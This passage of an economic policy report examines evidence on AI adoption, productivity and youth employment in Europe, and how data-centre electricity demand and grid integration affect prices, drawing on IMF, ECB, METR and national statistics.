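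The IMF acknowledged this problem in its account of the December 2025 workshop, listing physical and organisational bottlenecks among the limits on near-term gains. Its 1 percent estimate does not explicitly account for these bottlenecks. This biases the estimate upward, although its assumptions about older, weaker AI bias it downward.

### What trials cannot measure

A trial usually adds AI to a workplace that otherwise stays the same. The insurance company might eventually let AI settle simple claims from start to finish and assign its staff to disputes. It could then save far more than 1.3 percent, but a study that times individual tasks would not measure that saving. The programmers in METR's second experiment had already begun to choose different kinds of work because they had agents.

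Trials also provide little evidence about workers who lose their jobs. Participants stay employed throughout the trial, and employers' data on a worker end when that person leaves. If a former clerk spends a year unemployed, the economy loses output, but the loss does not appear in the former employer's data.

A trial at one firm also can't show what happens to prices once competitors have the same tool. The firms may all cut prices, in which case customers get most of the benefit. Competition can also distort studies that compare firms adopting AI at different times. If an early adopter takes orders from a firm in the comparison group, the first grows and the second shrinks. Both changes add to the measured gain from AI, even though total output hasn't changed.

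Finally, trials take time, and AI models change quickly. METR noted in its survey report that, apart from its own two trials, the most relevant experiments mostly dated from 2024 or earlier. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers examined internal data on the company's newest models instead of running a trial. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the researchers tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. This evidence is much more recent than any trial comparing work with and without AI, but the lack of a comparison group makes it harder to separate AI's contribution from the company's other changes. An AI developer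 is also an unusual employer, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen at a bank or a tax office.

None of these experiments was designed to measure European workplaces. OODA Loop's *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* reports that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4 percent, but this finding came from a comparison of more than 12,000 European firms, not a trial. EU governments could produce better evidence cheaply when they introduce AI in their own tax and customs offices. If they can't equip every office at once, they could draw lots to decide which go first.

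## Survey and register data on AI use, productivity and jobs

European firms are adopting AI fast, but most use it lightly. Firms that adopt it seem to produce about 4 percent more per worker without cutting jobs, at least at first. Young people starting out in occupations exposed to AI may be doing worse, although studies disagree about why. National productivity figures don't yet show a clear effect of AI.

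### How many firms use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least 10 employees every year about their use of AI technologies, such as software that analyses text or generates images. The share using at least one of them rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of Eurostat's results. The share was highest in Denmark (42 percent), Finland (37.8 percent) and Sweden (35 percent), and lowest in Romania (5.2 percent), Poland (8.4 percent) and Bulgaria (8.5 percent), according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

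Some national statistics offices have since published figures for 2026:

| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 17 points |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 11 points |
| Latvia | 12% | 18.5% | 6 points |

The Finnish figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), the German ones from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the Latvian ones from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

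Finland's lead grew in percentage points, but the share rose by 40 to 50 percent in all three countries. At that pace, Latvia would reach Finland's 2026 level in less than three years. Misch and colleagues expected low-wage countries to use AI much less, and the ranking of countries so far fits that expectation. But a ranking can't show whether firms in poorer countries will settle at a lower level or are starting later. The IMF's warning about divergence within Europe is much more serious if they will settle at a lower level.

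A firm's size matters about as much as its country. In Latvia, 62.9 percent of large firms use AI, a higher share than among Finnish firms overall. Only 28.8 percent of medium-sized Latvian firms and 15.3 percent of small ones do. AI use also varies by industry. In Finland, it ranges from 96 percent of firms in publishing, telecoms and IT services to 32 percent in construction, according to the statistics office's fuller Finnish-language release, Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). Only 27 percent of Finnish firms had written rules or guidance on AI, about half the share that used it.

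### Why the surveys disagree

The ECB gets much higher figures. In December 2025, it surveyed about 6,000 firms in 12 euro countries, and around 70 percent said they used AI (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*). In Finland, the share was above 80 percent, whereas the national statistics office found 38 percent in spring 2025 and 55 percent in spring 2026.

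Much of this gap probably comes from how the survey questions differed. The ECB counted firms that were only experimenting with AI, and it included robotic process automation, software that copies routine steps such as moving data between forms. Differences in firm size can't explain the gap, because the ECB included firms with fewer than 10 employees, which use AI less than larger ones. Leaving them out would have raised its figure further.

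| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU firms with 10 or more staff, 2025 | Any AI technology in Eurostat's survey | 20% |
| Small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms, 2026 | AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
| Euro area firms of all sizes, late 2025 | Any use, including experiments | about 70% |
| The same firms | "Significant" use | 7% |
| Employed people in the euro area, 2026 | Any use at work | 52% |
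| People in the EU | Generative AI in the past three months, for any purpose | 32.7% |

The 42 percent comes from a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, which Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes. Algorithmic management means using software to assign or monitor work, and some firms do that without what most people would call AI. The last figure, from the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, includes pensioners and students. It is 64 percent among people aged 16 to 24 and 7 percent among those aged 65 to 74.

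Firms and workers can also give different answers about the same workplace. A firm counts as a user whether one person in marketing tries a chatbot or the whole claims department depends on it. Employees may use AI without telling their managers, in which case the firm may report that it doesn't use AI.

The share of firms that use AI significantly, 7 percent, is probably the most informative of these figures for productivity, even though managers decided for themselves what "significant" meant. That share is almost the same for firms of every size, although about 87 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI at all, compared with 60 percent of the smallest firms. In the Netherlands and Belgium, nearly one firm in five uses AI significantly. Significant use is also unusually common among firms founded since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because they had no old systems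 or habits to replace.

Firms that use little or no AI most often cite a lack of AI skills, followed by worries about data and privacy and by incompatible systems. This supports the Dublin paper's emphasis on skills. The research by Misch and colleagues supports it less, because they found no separate effect of education after accounting for wages. But managers don't always know what is holding their firms back. About 80 percent of firms in the ECB's survey underestimated how many of their competitors were investing in AI. When researchers told a randomly chosen group of firms the real figures, those firms raised the share of investment they planned to spend on AI by nearly 2 percentage points. Some firms may therefore be slow to adopt AI because they underestimate how many of their competitors are investing in it.

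### Comparing Europe with the United States

The size of Europe's AI gap with the United States depends on whether one looks at use or investment. Ferrando and colleagues cite research by Yotzov and others that found about 70 percent of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia used some form of AI. That is about the same as the ECB's figure for the euro area. Most of the difference between the American 70 percent and Eurostat's 20 percent comes from how the surveys word their questions.

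Lane presented the ECB's estimates of the spending gap between the euro area and the United States in a speech in San Francisco on 30 October 2026, *AI adoption in Europe* (ECB, 2026). Digital investment was 3.3 percent of GDP in the euro area and 7.3 percent in the United States in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026). But American data centres also serve European customers, so the difference in spending exaggerates the difference in use. The spending gap is more relevant to the IMF's worry about depending on foreign suppliers than to its productivity estimate.

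### How much time workers say they save

Lane also gave figures for workers. The share of employed people using AI at work doubled from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or about 7.7 percent of working time. If that were typical of all users, the total saving would be:

0.52 × 7.7 percent = 4 percent of all working time

That would be a very large gain for two or three years of adoption. Even after multiplying the 4 percent by labour's share of costs, it is more than twice the 1.1 percent productivity gain that the IMF expects from AI over five years. But there are good reasons to distrust the figure. METR's programmers believed that AI had reduced the time they spent on their work by 20 percent, when it had increased it by 19 percent. Even an accurately measured time saving raises output only if workers use the time to produce more,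 and some will work at an easier pace instead.

### Output per worker in firms that adopt AI

Well-run firms may adopt AI first, so in a simple comparison of adopters with other firms, the results of good management can look like effects of AI. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to separate the two by using American firms as a guide.

Researchers linked a European Investment Bank survey of firms in the EU and the United States to company accounts, which gave them data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms. They then matched each European firm with American firms of similar size, sector, investment intensity and other characteristics, as they explain in a column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. The share of these American firms that use AI indicates how well the technology suits that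 kind of business, and it does not depend on how well the European firm is run.

Economists call such an outside influence an *instrumental variable*. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of adopting AI = difference in productivity between two groups ÷ difference in their AI use

Aldasoro and colleagues found that adopting AI raises a firm's productivity by 4 percent. An example with invented numbers shows how such an estimate works. Suppose that 50 percent of the American counterparts use AI for one group of European firms and 30 percent for another. Among the European firms themselves, 40 percent use AI in the first group and 25 percent in the second, and the first group produces 0.6 percent more per worker. If the 15-point difference in AI use explains the whole productivity gap, adopting AI raises a firm's productivity by 0.6 ÷ 0.15, or 4 percent.

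They found no reduction in employment in the short run, and workers in firms that adopted AI earned higher wages. Medium and large firms had most of the productivity gains, and the gains were greater in firms that also invested in software, data or training. Among large firms, 45 percent used AI, compared with 24 percent of small firms.

The method works only if American adoption is related to European productivity solely through European adoption. If demand for online advertising boomed in both the United States and Europe, for example, advertising firms in both places would have had more sales per worker and more money for AI, and the 4 percent would include part of the boom. Matching firms by sector and size does not solve this, because the boom would affect similar firms in both places. The estimate is still better evidence than a plain comparison of users and non-users.

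Another problem with using the 4 percent to check the IMF's forecast is that Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to *capital deepening*, which means more equipment and software per worker. The IMF's 1 percent is a gain in TFP, which excludes the contribution of extra capital. If capital deepening explained the entire 4 percent, the effect on TFP would be zero.

Other European studies find weaker or less certain effects. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in average productivity between AI users and non-users. Users did report higher productivity more often in information technology and in research and development, even when they used AI only a little. The measure was rougher because it came from firms' answers about changes in turnover and staff, and it could easily have missed small gains. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study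 for the business association Eurochambres, found that higher AI adoption went together with higher labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, neither of which is a chatbot. Colajanni's method removes lasting differences, such as Denmark always being more productive than Bulgaria, but productivity growth could still be leading firms to adopt AI rather than the reverse.

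Few European firms say they adopted AI to save on staff. In the ECB's survey, 62 percent of firms using AI cited better business processes and 15 percent cited lower labour costs. Firms using AI also tended to expect their workforce to grow. These answers are hard to reconcile with widespread layoffs, but they do not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms probably find it easier to invest in AI.

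### What happens to workers in exposed jobs

Employers' data on total staff can fail to show large changes for particular people. Two studies of individual workers, one Danish and one American, have shaped much of the debate and seem to contradict each other.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of the workers' jobs, pay and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers did not. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects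 larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their time, but their pay rose by only a small fraction of that gain.

Registers have an advantage over workplace trials because they still cover people who leave their employer. But Humlum and Vestergaard studied the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents could take over whole tasks. They also started with people who already had jobs.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied younger workers using records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. Between late 2022 and July 2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent, while the number of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent.

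A firm in trouble may cut junior staff in every occupation, so the three economists also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firms. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, or by 16 percent in a later version of the paper. Pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

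The main objection is that the decline began around the time ChatGPT was released, when few firms could have reorganised their junior work around it. US interest rates had also risen sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The comparison within firms controls for a company's general difficulties, but not for a decision to stop training young programmers because borrowing has become expensive. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found similar results after excluding technology firms, which weakens this objection but does not rule it out.

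In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no unusual change in the mix of American occupations. Both findings can be right, because people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. They could lose a sixth of their jobs without much effect on the national mix.

The Danish and American results can also be reconciled. If a bank keeps its analysts but stops hiring new ones, the analysts' pay and hours stay the same, so a study of existing employees will find no effect, while a count of young employees will show a fall. But this doesn't establish that AI caused the fall.

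### Young workers in Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland's Department of Finance produced some of the newest European figures. Hrynczuk sorted sectors by how exposed their workers are to AI and how likely AI is to replace those workers. The table compares average employment in the year to March 2026 with average employment in the year to March 2024.

| Risk from AI | All ages | Ages 15–29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
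| High | +1.5% | −4.3% |
| Medium | +6.6% | +7.3% |
| Low | +5.0% | +5.2% |
| Whole economy | +4.5% | +2.4% |

Young people did at least as well as everyone else in the medium- and low-risk sectors, so a general slump in youth employment doesn't explain the fall in the high-risk ones. The change was far larger in information and communication technology, where employment of people under 30 fell by 37.5 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, while employment of those aged 30 to 59 rose by 8.3 percent. Total employment in the sector barely changed.

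The department itself called the figures "early signals, not final conclusions". Ireland's technology sector depends heavily on American multinationals, which were cutting back worldwide for reasons other than AI. Hrynczuk also compared whole sectors, so receptionists and programmers at the same company count together, whereas Brynjolfsson and the others compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm.

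Irish school-leavers may already be reacting. The share of higher-education applicants whose first choice was a computing degree fell from 5.2 percent in 2023 to 3.7 percent in 2026. If the jobs come back, Ireland will have fewer computing graduates to fill them.

The Dutch government's *Geannoteerde agenda* offers the reassurance that unemployment is not rising faster in exposed occupations. This is compatible with the Irish figures, because statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who has never worked as an analyst isn't counted as an unemployed analyst, and one who takes a job in a café isn't counted as unemployed. Unemployment by occupation therefore helps detect layoffs but can miss a hiring freeze almost completely. Also counting how many people under 30 start jobs in each occupation would give ministries an early warning.

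### New skills and the net effect on jobs

The skill-shortage index that ministers saw in Dublin comes from *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), in which Florence Jaumotte and colleagues at the IMF studied online job adverts. About one advert in ten in advanced economies, and about one in twenty in emerging economies, lists at least one new skill, meaning one that employers have only recently begun to request. More than half of the new skills are in information technology. In the United Kingdom and the United States, adverts that list one new skill offer about 3 percent more pay.

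The index's comparison of demand for skills with the supply of graduates can mislead, because a country can be short of experienced AI engineers while its new computing graduates look for work. Ireland, for example, has 39.5 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per 1,000 people in their twenties, compared with about 22 in the EU, according to Hrynczuk. That suggests an ample supply of graduates but doesn't show whether employers are hiring beginners.

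Jaumotte and colleagues found that employment grew in places where more job adverts asked for new skills, partly because better-paid workers spent more on local services. They did not find the same benefit from AI skills. In regions with high demand for AI skills, employment in occupations that AI could easily take over was 3.6 percent lower after five years than in regions with less demand. Hrynczuk, summarizing the IMF's research, also reports that generative AI has been reducing entry-level hiring in the United States.

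These results give little support to Georgieva's statement in October that AI would have a positive net effect on jobs. The IMF's own evidence of job growth concerns new skills as a whole, and its evidence on AI points to lower employment in vulnerable occupations. Aldasoro and colleagues found no change in employment. AI could still create more work than it destroys, as new technology in general may well do, but Georgieva's worry about young people losing routine professional jobs has better support.

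The economy can also gain while the industry that produces the gains loses jobs. In a simulation that Lane presented in October, TFP in IT services rises by 30 percent in every country. By 2030, output in the euro area is up 3.8 percent and real wages are up 4.3 percent, but employment in the IT sector is down 4.4 percent. The 30 percent is an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how likely this outcome is. It does show that demand for software may not grow enough to keep all the programmers employed.

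### Why national productivity figures show so little

American productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the past three years, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. But the acceleration began before most companies had adopted AI, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), so it is hard to know how much of it is due to AI. Europe has had no comparable acceleration. In March, Lane described the effects of AI on euro area productivity and employment as limited and uncertain.

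**Slow spread** would be enough to hide a gain of the size that Aldasoro and colleagues found. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of EU firms using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points. If each new user became 4 percent more productive, and the new users were of average size, the effect on the economy would be:

0.065 × 4 percent = 0.26 percent in a year, or less than 0.07 percent a quarter

Euro area GDP grew by 0.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by a provisional 0.4 percent in the third. A contribution of 0.07 percent from AI would be too small to notice next to that difference, and statisticians could still revise the figures by more than that. The true contribution could be larger, because big firms adopt AI more often, or smaller, because many new users are only experimenting.

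**Adjustment costs** could make productivity fall at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has five of them spend a year cleaning up its data and redesigning its procedures for AI. The firm produces 5 percent less with the same staff. Its accountants record the five salaries as ordinary costs, although the firm has in effect built something that will be useful for years. When the work is finished, output per worker rises again, perhaps to well above the old level. This is the J-curve that Lane described. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also stresses in *The AI Moment* (Daly, 2026) that economic transformations take time, and recommends looking for early signs in businesses as well as in the data.

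**Mismeasurement** is another possible explanation. Statisticians often estimate the output of public offices from their spending because their services aren't sold. If a tax office uses AI to check twice as many returns with the same staff and budget, its measured output may not change. The public-sector uses of AI that the IMF recommended to ministers are therefore among the least likely to show up in productivity figures. But measurement problems can't easily explain weak growth in industries that sell things people can count, unless those problems have become worse since AI arrived.

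The simplest explanation is that the effects are small. Danish chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, and only 7 percent of euro area firms use AI significantly. Some of the gains at individual firms come from taking customers from competitors, which adds nothing to national output.

The time savings that workers report to the ECB can be roughly checked against productivity growth. The share of workers using AI rose by 26 percentage points in two years. If each new user had turned the reported saving of 7.7 percent into extra output, this alone would have raised labour productivity by about 1 percent a year. The Commission expected the whole euro area economy to grow by about that much in 2026, so a gain of this size would be easy to see. Most of the reported saving therefore either isn't real or hasn't yet become extra output. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the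 calculation counts only people who use AI.

Data from the next few years should help distinguish between the explanations. If AI's slow spread is the main one, productivity growth should pick up first in industries that use AI heavily. Ferrando and colleagues found gains in information technology and research, which are an early hint of this. If adjustment costs matter most, early adopters should improve after a weak start. If significant use rises far above 7 percent while productivity stays flat in the industries that use AI heavily, the most likely explanation will be that AI's effects are small.

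## Electricity: measured demand, grid congestion and price models

Data centres use a small share of Europe's electricity overall but a large share in a few cities. IMF economists estimate that data centre growth will raise average European electricity prices by less than 1 percent by 2030 if power grids and renewable energy expand normally, and by 3.6 percent if they don't. The IMF also told ministers that all countries would gain from a more connected European grid. Even if each country gains overall, some consumers in places where power is cheap would probably pay more.

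### How much electricity goes to AI

The Dublin paper's figure of 3 percent covers all data centres, including those that store photographs, stream films and run banks' payment systems. AI's share has to be estimated, because meters record only a building's total electricity use.

One method is to count the specialised chips that manufacturers ship and multiply by the power each chip draws. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), the IMF's main study of AI and electricity, reports that Alex de Vries used this method to estimate that AI could consume 127 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year worldwide by 2027. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for nearly 300,000 homes using 3,500 kilowatt-hours each a year. The world's data centres used 400 to 500 TWh in total in 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, projected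 in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that servers with AI chips would account for almost half of the growth in data centres' consumption by 2030, which means that much of the growth would happen without AI.

Forecasts for Europe differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about how much data centres use now.

| Forecast | Area | Starting point | Around 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, 2025 | Europe | about 65 TWh (2024) | about 110 TWh |
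| McKinsey growth rates, used by Bogmans and colleagues | EU and UK | 60 TWh (2023) | 141 TWh |
| Study summarised by Sonnenseite | EU | about 80 TWh | 168 TWh |
| IEA, 2024, extended by Bogmans and colleagues | EU | 110 TWh (2022) | 205 TWh |
| Eurelectric, 2026 | Europe | | 149–287 TWh |

The German website Sonnenseite expects data centres' share of EU electricity demand to rise from about 2 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2030. The highest forecast comes from Eurelectric, the association of Europe's electricity companies, whose members sell power to data centres. Eurelectric still expects data centres to account for only about 28 percent of the growth in Europe's electricity demand by 2030 (pagenews.gr, 2026). Electric cars, heat pumps and industry would account for much of the rest.

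### How a small share overloads a grid

Suppose a country uses 10,000 megawatts on average and its data centres use 300, or 3 percent. If they were spread evenly, they would add little to demand in any one place. But suppose they are all on the edge of one city, where the lines and substations can deliver 1,000 megawatts and homes and offices need 800 on a winter evening. The city then needs 1,100 megawatts and can get only 1,000, however much spare power the rest of the country has. Data centres also run day and night, so unlike a factory with a single shift, they don't free up capacity in the evening.

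Data centres' electricity use is concentrated in certain places, including Frankfurt and Dublin in Europe. Data centres use between 30 and 80 percent of the electricity in some EU cities, and new projects can wait up to 13 years for a grid connection, according to a report by the research group Ember, described in Energy Central's *Grids for data centers*. In the United States, data centres used about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 but 26 percent of Virginia's, Bogmans and colleagues report.

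Electricity's share of company costs helps explain why companies don't just move to where power is cheap. Using the accounts of listed companies, Bogmans and colleagues found that electricity made up only about 1.5 percent of total costs at large technology firms that develop and run AI, although the share had nearly doubled since 2019. At companies that only operate data centres, it was 13 to 15 percent. Electricity that is 20 percent cheaper would therefore save a technology firm about 0.3 percent of its costs and a specialist operator almost 3 percent. For the technology firm, being close to customers and skilled staff could easily be worth more than that.

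The IMF's measure of congestion does not capture this local problem well. The Dublin paper counts the share of hours in which use exceeds 90 percent of capacity. *Powering Europe* (Kostial 2026), a presentation by a deputy director of the IMF's European department, used the same threshold to track flows between Germany and its neighbours on one side and the Nordic countries and southern Europe on the other. Used that way, the measure shows when lines between countries are full, but a substation in Frankfurt can be at capacity even when a cable between Denmark and Germany has plenty to spare.

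### Dublin

Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. The share had already reached 18 percent in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so ordinary cloud computing caused most of the rise. Data centres used about 7 TWh in 2024, an average of 800 megawatts, and most of them are in or near Dublin.

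EirGrid, which runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, responded in early 2022 by saying it expected to connect no new data centres in the Dublin area before 2028. Sites that already had contracts could still be built or expanded, which is one reason consumption kept growing.

In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, published a new national policy for data centres. A new data centre must have power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand, and must offer that capacity to the electricity market. Within six years of starting up, it must also get at least 80 percent of the electricity it uses each year from new renewable projects in Ireland. Network companies still consider whether the grid at the proposed location has spare capacity.

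The rules would require a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts to have 100 megawatts of its own generation or storage. They would also require about 700 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year, the output of roughly 270 megawatts of wind turbines averaging 30 percent of their maximum output. The turbines reduce emissions over the year but may be standing still on a calm winter evening, when the grid is most likely to be short of power. The backup plant can run then, but it will often burn gas.

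The policy makes developers pay for capacity that other customers might otherwise have paid for. Large technology companies can probably afford it, while smaller operators may go elsewhere. It is unlikely to reverse the trend, since the credit-rating agency Moody's forecasts that data centres will use 30 percent of Ireland's electricity and 17 percent of the Netherlands' by 2035 (Robinson, 2026, *The European datacentre boom threatens higher energy bills unless governments intervene*).

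### How *Power Hungry* estimates the effect on prices

Bogmans and colleagues used a general equilibrium model, IMF-ENV, to estimate how this demand will affect prices. It is the same type of model that Cerutti and colleagues used for world output, and it has 25 regions, 36 industries and eight ways of generating electricity. The estimate took four steps.

1. They simulated the world economy to 2030 without an AI boom, using the energy policies in force by 2024.
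2. They took forecasts of data centres' electricity use. For the EU and the UK, they started with 60 TWh in 2023 and assumed growth of 13 percent a year, a rate based on Germany, France and Italy: 60 × 1.13⁷ ≈ 141 TWh in 2030.
3. They made the information technology industry more productive in the model. It then grows and buys more electricity, and they chose the productivity gain so that its consumption would match the forecast.
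4. They compared electricity prices in 2030 with and without this gain.

In Europe, the boom raises the supply of electricity by 3 percent, or 145 TWh. Power companies have to use more expensive plants, which raises prices, but only slightly because in the model they have time to build new ones. On these figures, prices rise by about 0.15 percent for each extra 1 percent of supply.

Bogmans and colleagues then limited the growth of solar and wind power to its average rate over the previous five years and allowed no investment in grids beyond what was planned without AI.

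| Electricity price in 2030, compared with no AI boom | Europe | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grids and renewables can expand | +0.45% | +0.9% | +0.35% |
| Both are held back | +3.6% | +8.6% | +5.3% |

For a household that pays €1,050 a year for electricity, a 0.45 percent increase adds less than €5, and a 3.6 percent increase adds about €38. Limits on the grid matter more than limits on renewables. When the grid can't grow, data centres can get more power only if others use less, and energy-intensive factories are among the first to cut back. In the American simulation, growth in those industries falls by 0.3 percentage points a year.

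Subsidies for wind and solar power reduce the price increase, but in the model they cost taxpayers between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of GDP, depending on the country. A family could therefore save a few euros on electricity and pay more than that in tax. The subsidies also cut emissions. Without them, the boom raises Europe's greenhouse gas emissions by 3.7 percent in 2030.

Ministers can use these numbers to compare a flexible grid with a rigid one, but the price increases themselves depend on several assumptions that probably don't hold.

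The first problem is that the model's demand forecast may be too low. Eurelectric's upper figure is 287 TWh, twice the model's 141 TWh. If that figure is right, the price effect would be at least twice as large, and probably larger still if grids can't expand, because each further cut in other people's consumption is harder to achieve. Euronews' *Could Europe's AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026) reported in December that growth in data centres could add as much demand as all of Spain, also far more than the model forecasts.

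An error in the other direction is that the model's "AI" boom includes ordinary cloud computing, because the forecasts cover all data centres. Electricity prices will rise by the same amount whoever uses the servers, but AI would cause only part of the rise.

Bogmans and colleagues also chose the productivity gain to fit the electricity forecast, without separate evidence of AI's effect on productivity. The gain raises world economic growth by 0.5 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2030, slightly more than the average in Cerutti and colleagues' optimistic scenario. Bogmans and colleagues kept electricity's share of the European IT industry's costs at its 2017 level of about 1 percent, but let the American share rise to 4 percent. Europe's IT industry therefore has to grow a lot in the model before it uses 141 TWh. If AI instead makes the industry use more power for each euro of output,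 Europe could face the same electricity demand with a much smaller economic gain.

The published result is one average price change for Europe, so it cannot show how prices would change in Dublin or Frankfurt. It also leaves out electric cars and other new uses of electricity, which will compete for the same grid. Given the connection queues Ember found, the scenario with restricted grids looks closer to Europe's situation than the one without.

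### The unpublished study of market integration

The Dublin paper's main recommendation on energy is a more integrated European electricity market, and it relies on work by D'Arcangelo and colleagues. They simulated electricity prices in 2030 twice, once with higher demand from AI data centres and once with the same demand and a better-connected market. The Dublin paper charts both results as a simple average of the 27 EU countries and as an average weighted by each country's electricity use. Its text gives no figures, only the conclusion that integration can ease the pressure on prices.

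The IMF does not appear to have published the study by early December, so nobody outside the Fund can check its numbers or find out how many new power lines the simulation assumes and what they would cost.

The IMF's July annual review, *Euro Area Policies* (2026), includes two results from what appears to be the same study. New connections between EU countries reduce wholesale electricity prices by around 5 percent on average, and prices can fall at both ends of a new line. This reduction is much larger than the 0.45 percent increase that Bogmans and colleagues expect from data centres, but household bills would fall by a smaller percentage because wholesale power is only part of the bill.

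In *Estonia's Energy Transition*, Rojas-Romagosa (2026), one of D'Arcangelo's co-authors, used a general equilibrium model that includes AI data centres. He found that more domestic generation and closer integration would together lower Estonia's long-term electricity prices by a third, but the result doesn't show how much of this comes from integration. Estonia is also replacing ageing plants that burn oil shale, an expensive and dirty fuel, so other countries probably have less to gain.

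Kostial illustrated the benefits with British wholesale prices before and after the opening of Nemo Link, a cable between the UK and Belgium. The comparison is weak evidence because gas prices, the weather and the number of wind farms also change from year to year. A more convincing test would compare British prices with those in a similar market that had no new cable.

### How a cable lowers prices, and for whom

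Each hour, power plants offer electricity to the market, and the cheapest plants run first. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price for all of them. *Market coupling* links European markets. A researcher at the Fraunhofer institute told Clean Energy Wire that it ensures electricity is produced wherever in Europe it is cheapest, as long as the lines have enough capacity. When a line is full, prices on either side move apart.

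Northland and Southland are two invented countries. Northland has plenty of wind and hydropower, uses 5,000 megawatts and pays €40 per megawatt-hour. Southland burns gas, uses 10,000 megawatts and pays €100. They build a cable between them that can carry 1,000 megawatts. Northland now has to run slightly more expensive plants, and its price rises to €45. Southland can switch off its most expensive plants, and its price falls to €90.

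| Gain or loss per hour | Northland | Southland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers | −€25,000 | +€100,000 |
| Power companies | +€27,500 | −€95,000 |
| Half of the cable's income | +€22,500 | +€22,500 |
| Whole country | +€25,000 | +€27,500 |

The cable earns money because power bought at €45 is sold at €90. Both countries gain, before counting the cost of building the cable. But Northland's consumers lose €25,000 an hour, and Southland's power companies lose almost four times as much. The Dublin paper's claim that "all countries would gain" is compatible with both losses because it is about countries as a whole, not every group within them.

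The IMF's better argument is that even Northland's consumers may gain over a whole year. On a cold day without wind, Northland's own plants may be barely sufficient, and its price may jump to €400. With the cable, it can import power, and the price reaches only €200. If such hours make up 5 percent of the year, the average price changes as follows:

without the cable: 0.95 × €40 + 0.05 × €400 = €58

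with the cable: 0.95 × €45 + 0.05 × €200 = €52.75

Northland's consumers then pay less on average, although they pay slightly more in most hours. But if the expensive hours make up only 1 percent of the year, the average rises from €43.60 to €46.55. So whether consumers in a low-price country gain depends on how often it runs short of power. In its July review, the IMF was careful to write that low-price countries "can" gain, but ministers in Dublin read that they would.

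Sweden cancelled the Hansa PowerBridge, a planned cable to Germany. Allianz's *Plug, baby, plug* uses the decision as an example of the political tension that arises when countries with cheap electricity fear higher costs. Countries with expensive electricity may also object to cheap imports that undercut their own producers, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer on an earlier IMF paper.

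Data centres could worsen this conflict. More cables would let operators in Frankfurt buy more Nordic power, and Swedish households would have to compete with them for it. A government could compensate its consumers, for instance by using its share of the cable's income to reduce grid charges. In the example, Northland's share covers 90 percent of what its consumers lose, and a small tax on the power companies' extra profit would cover the rest.

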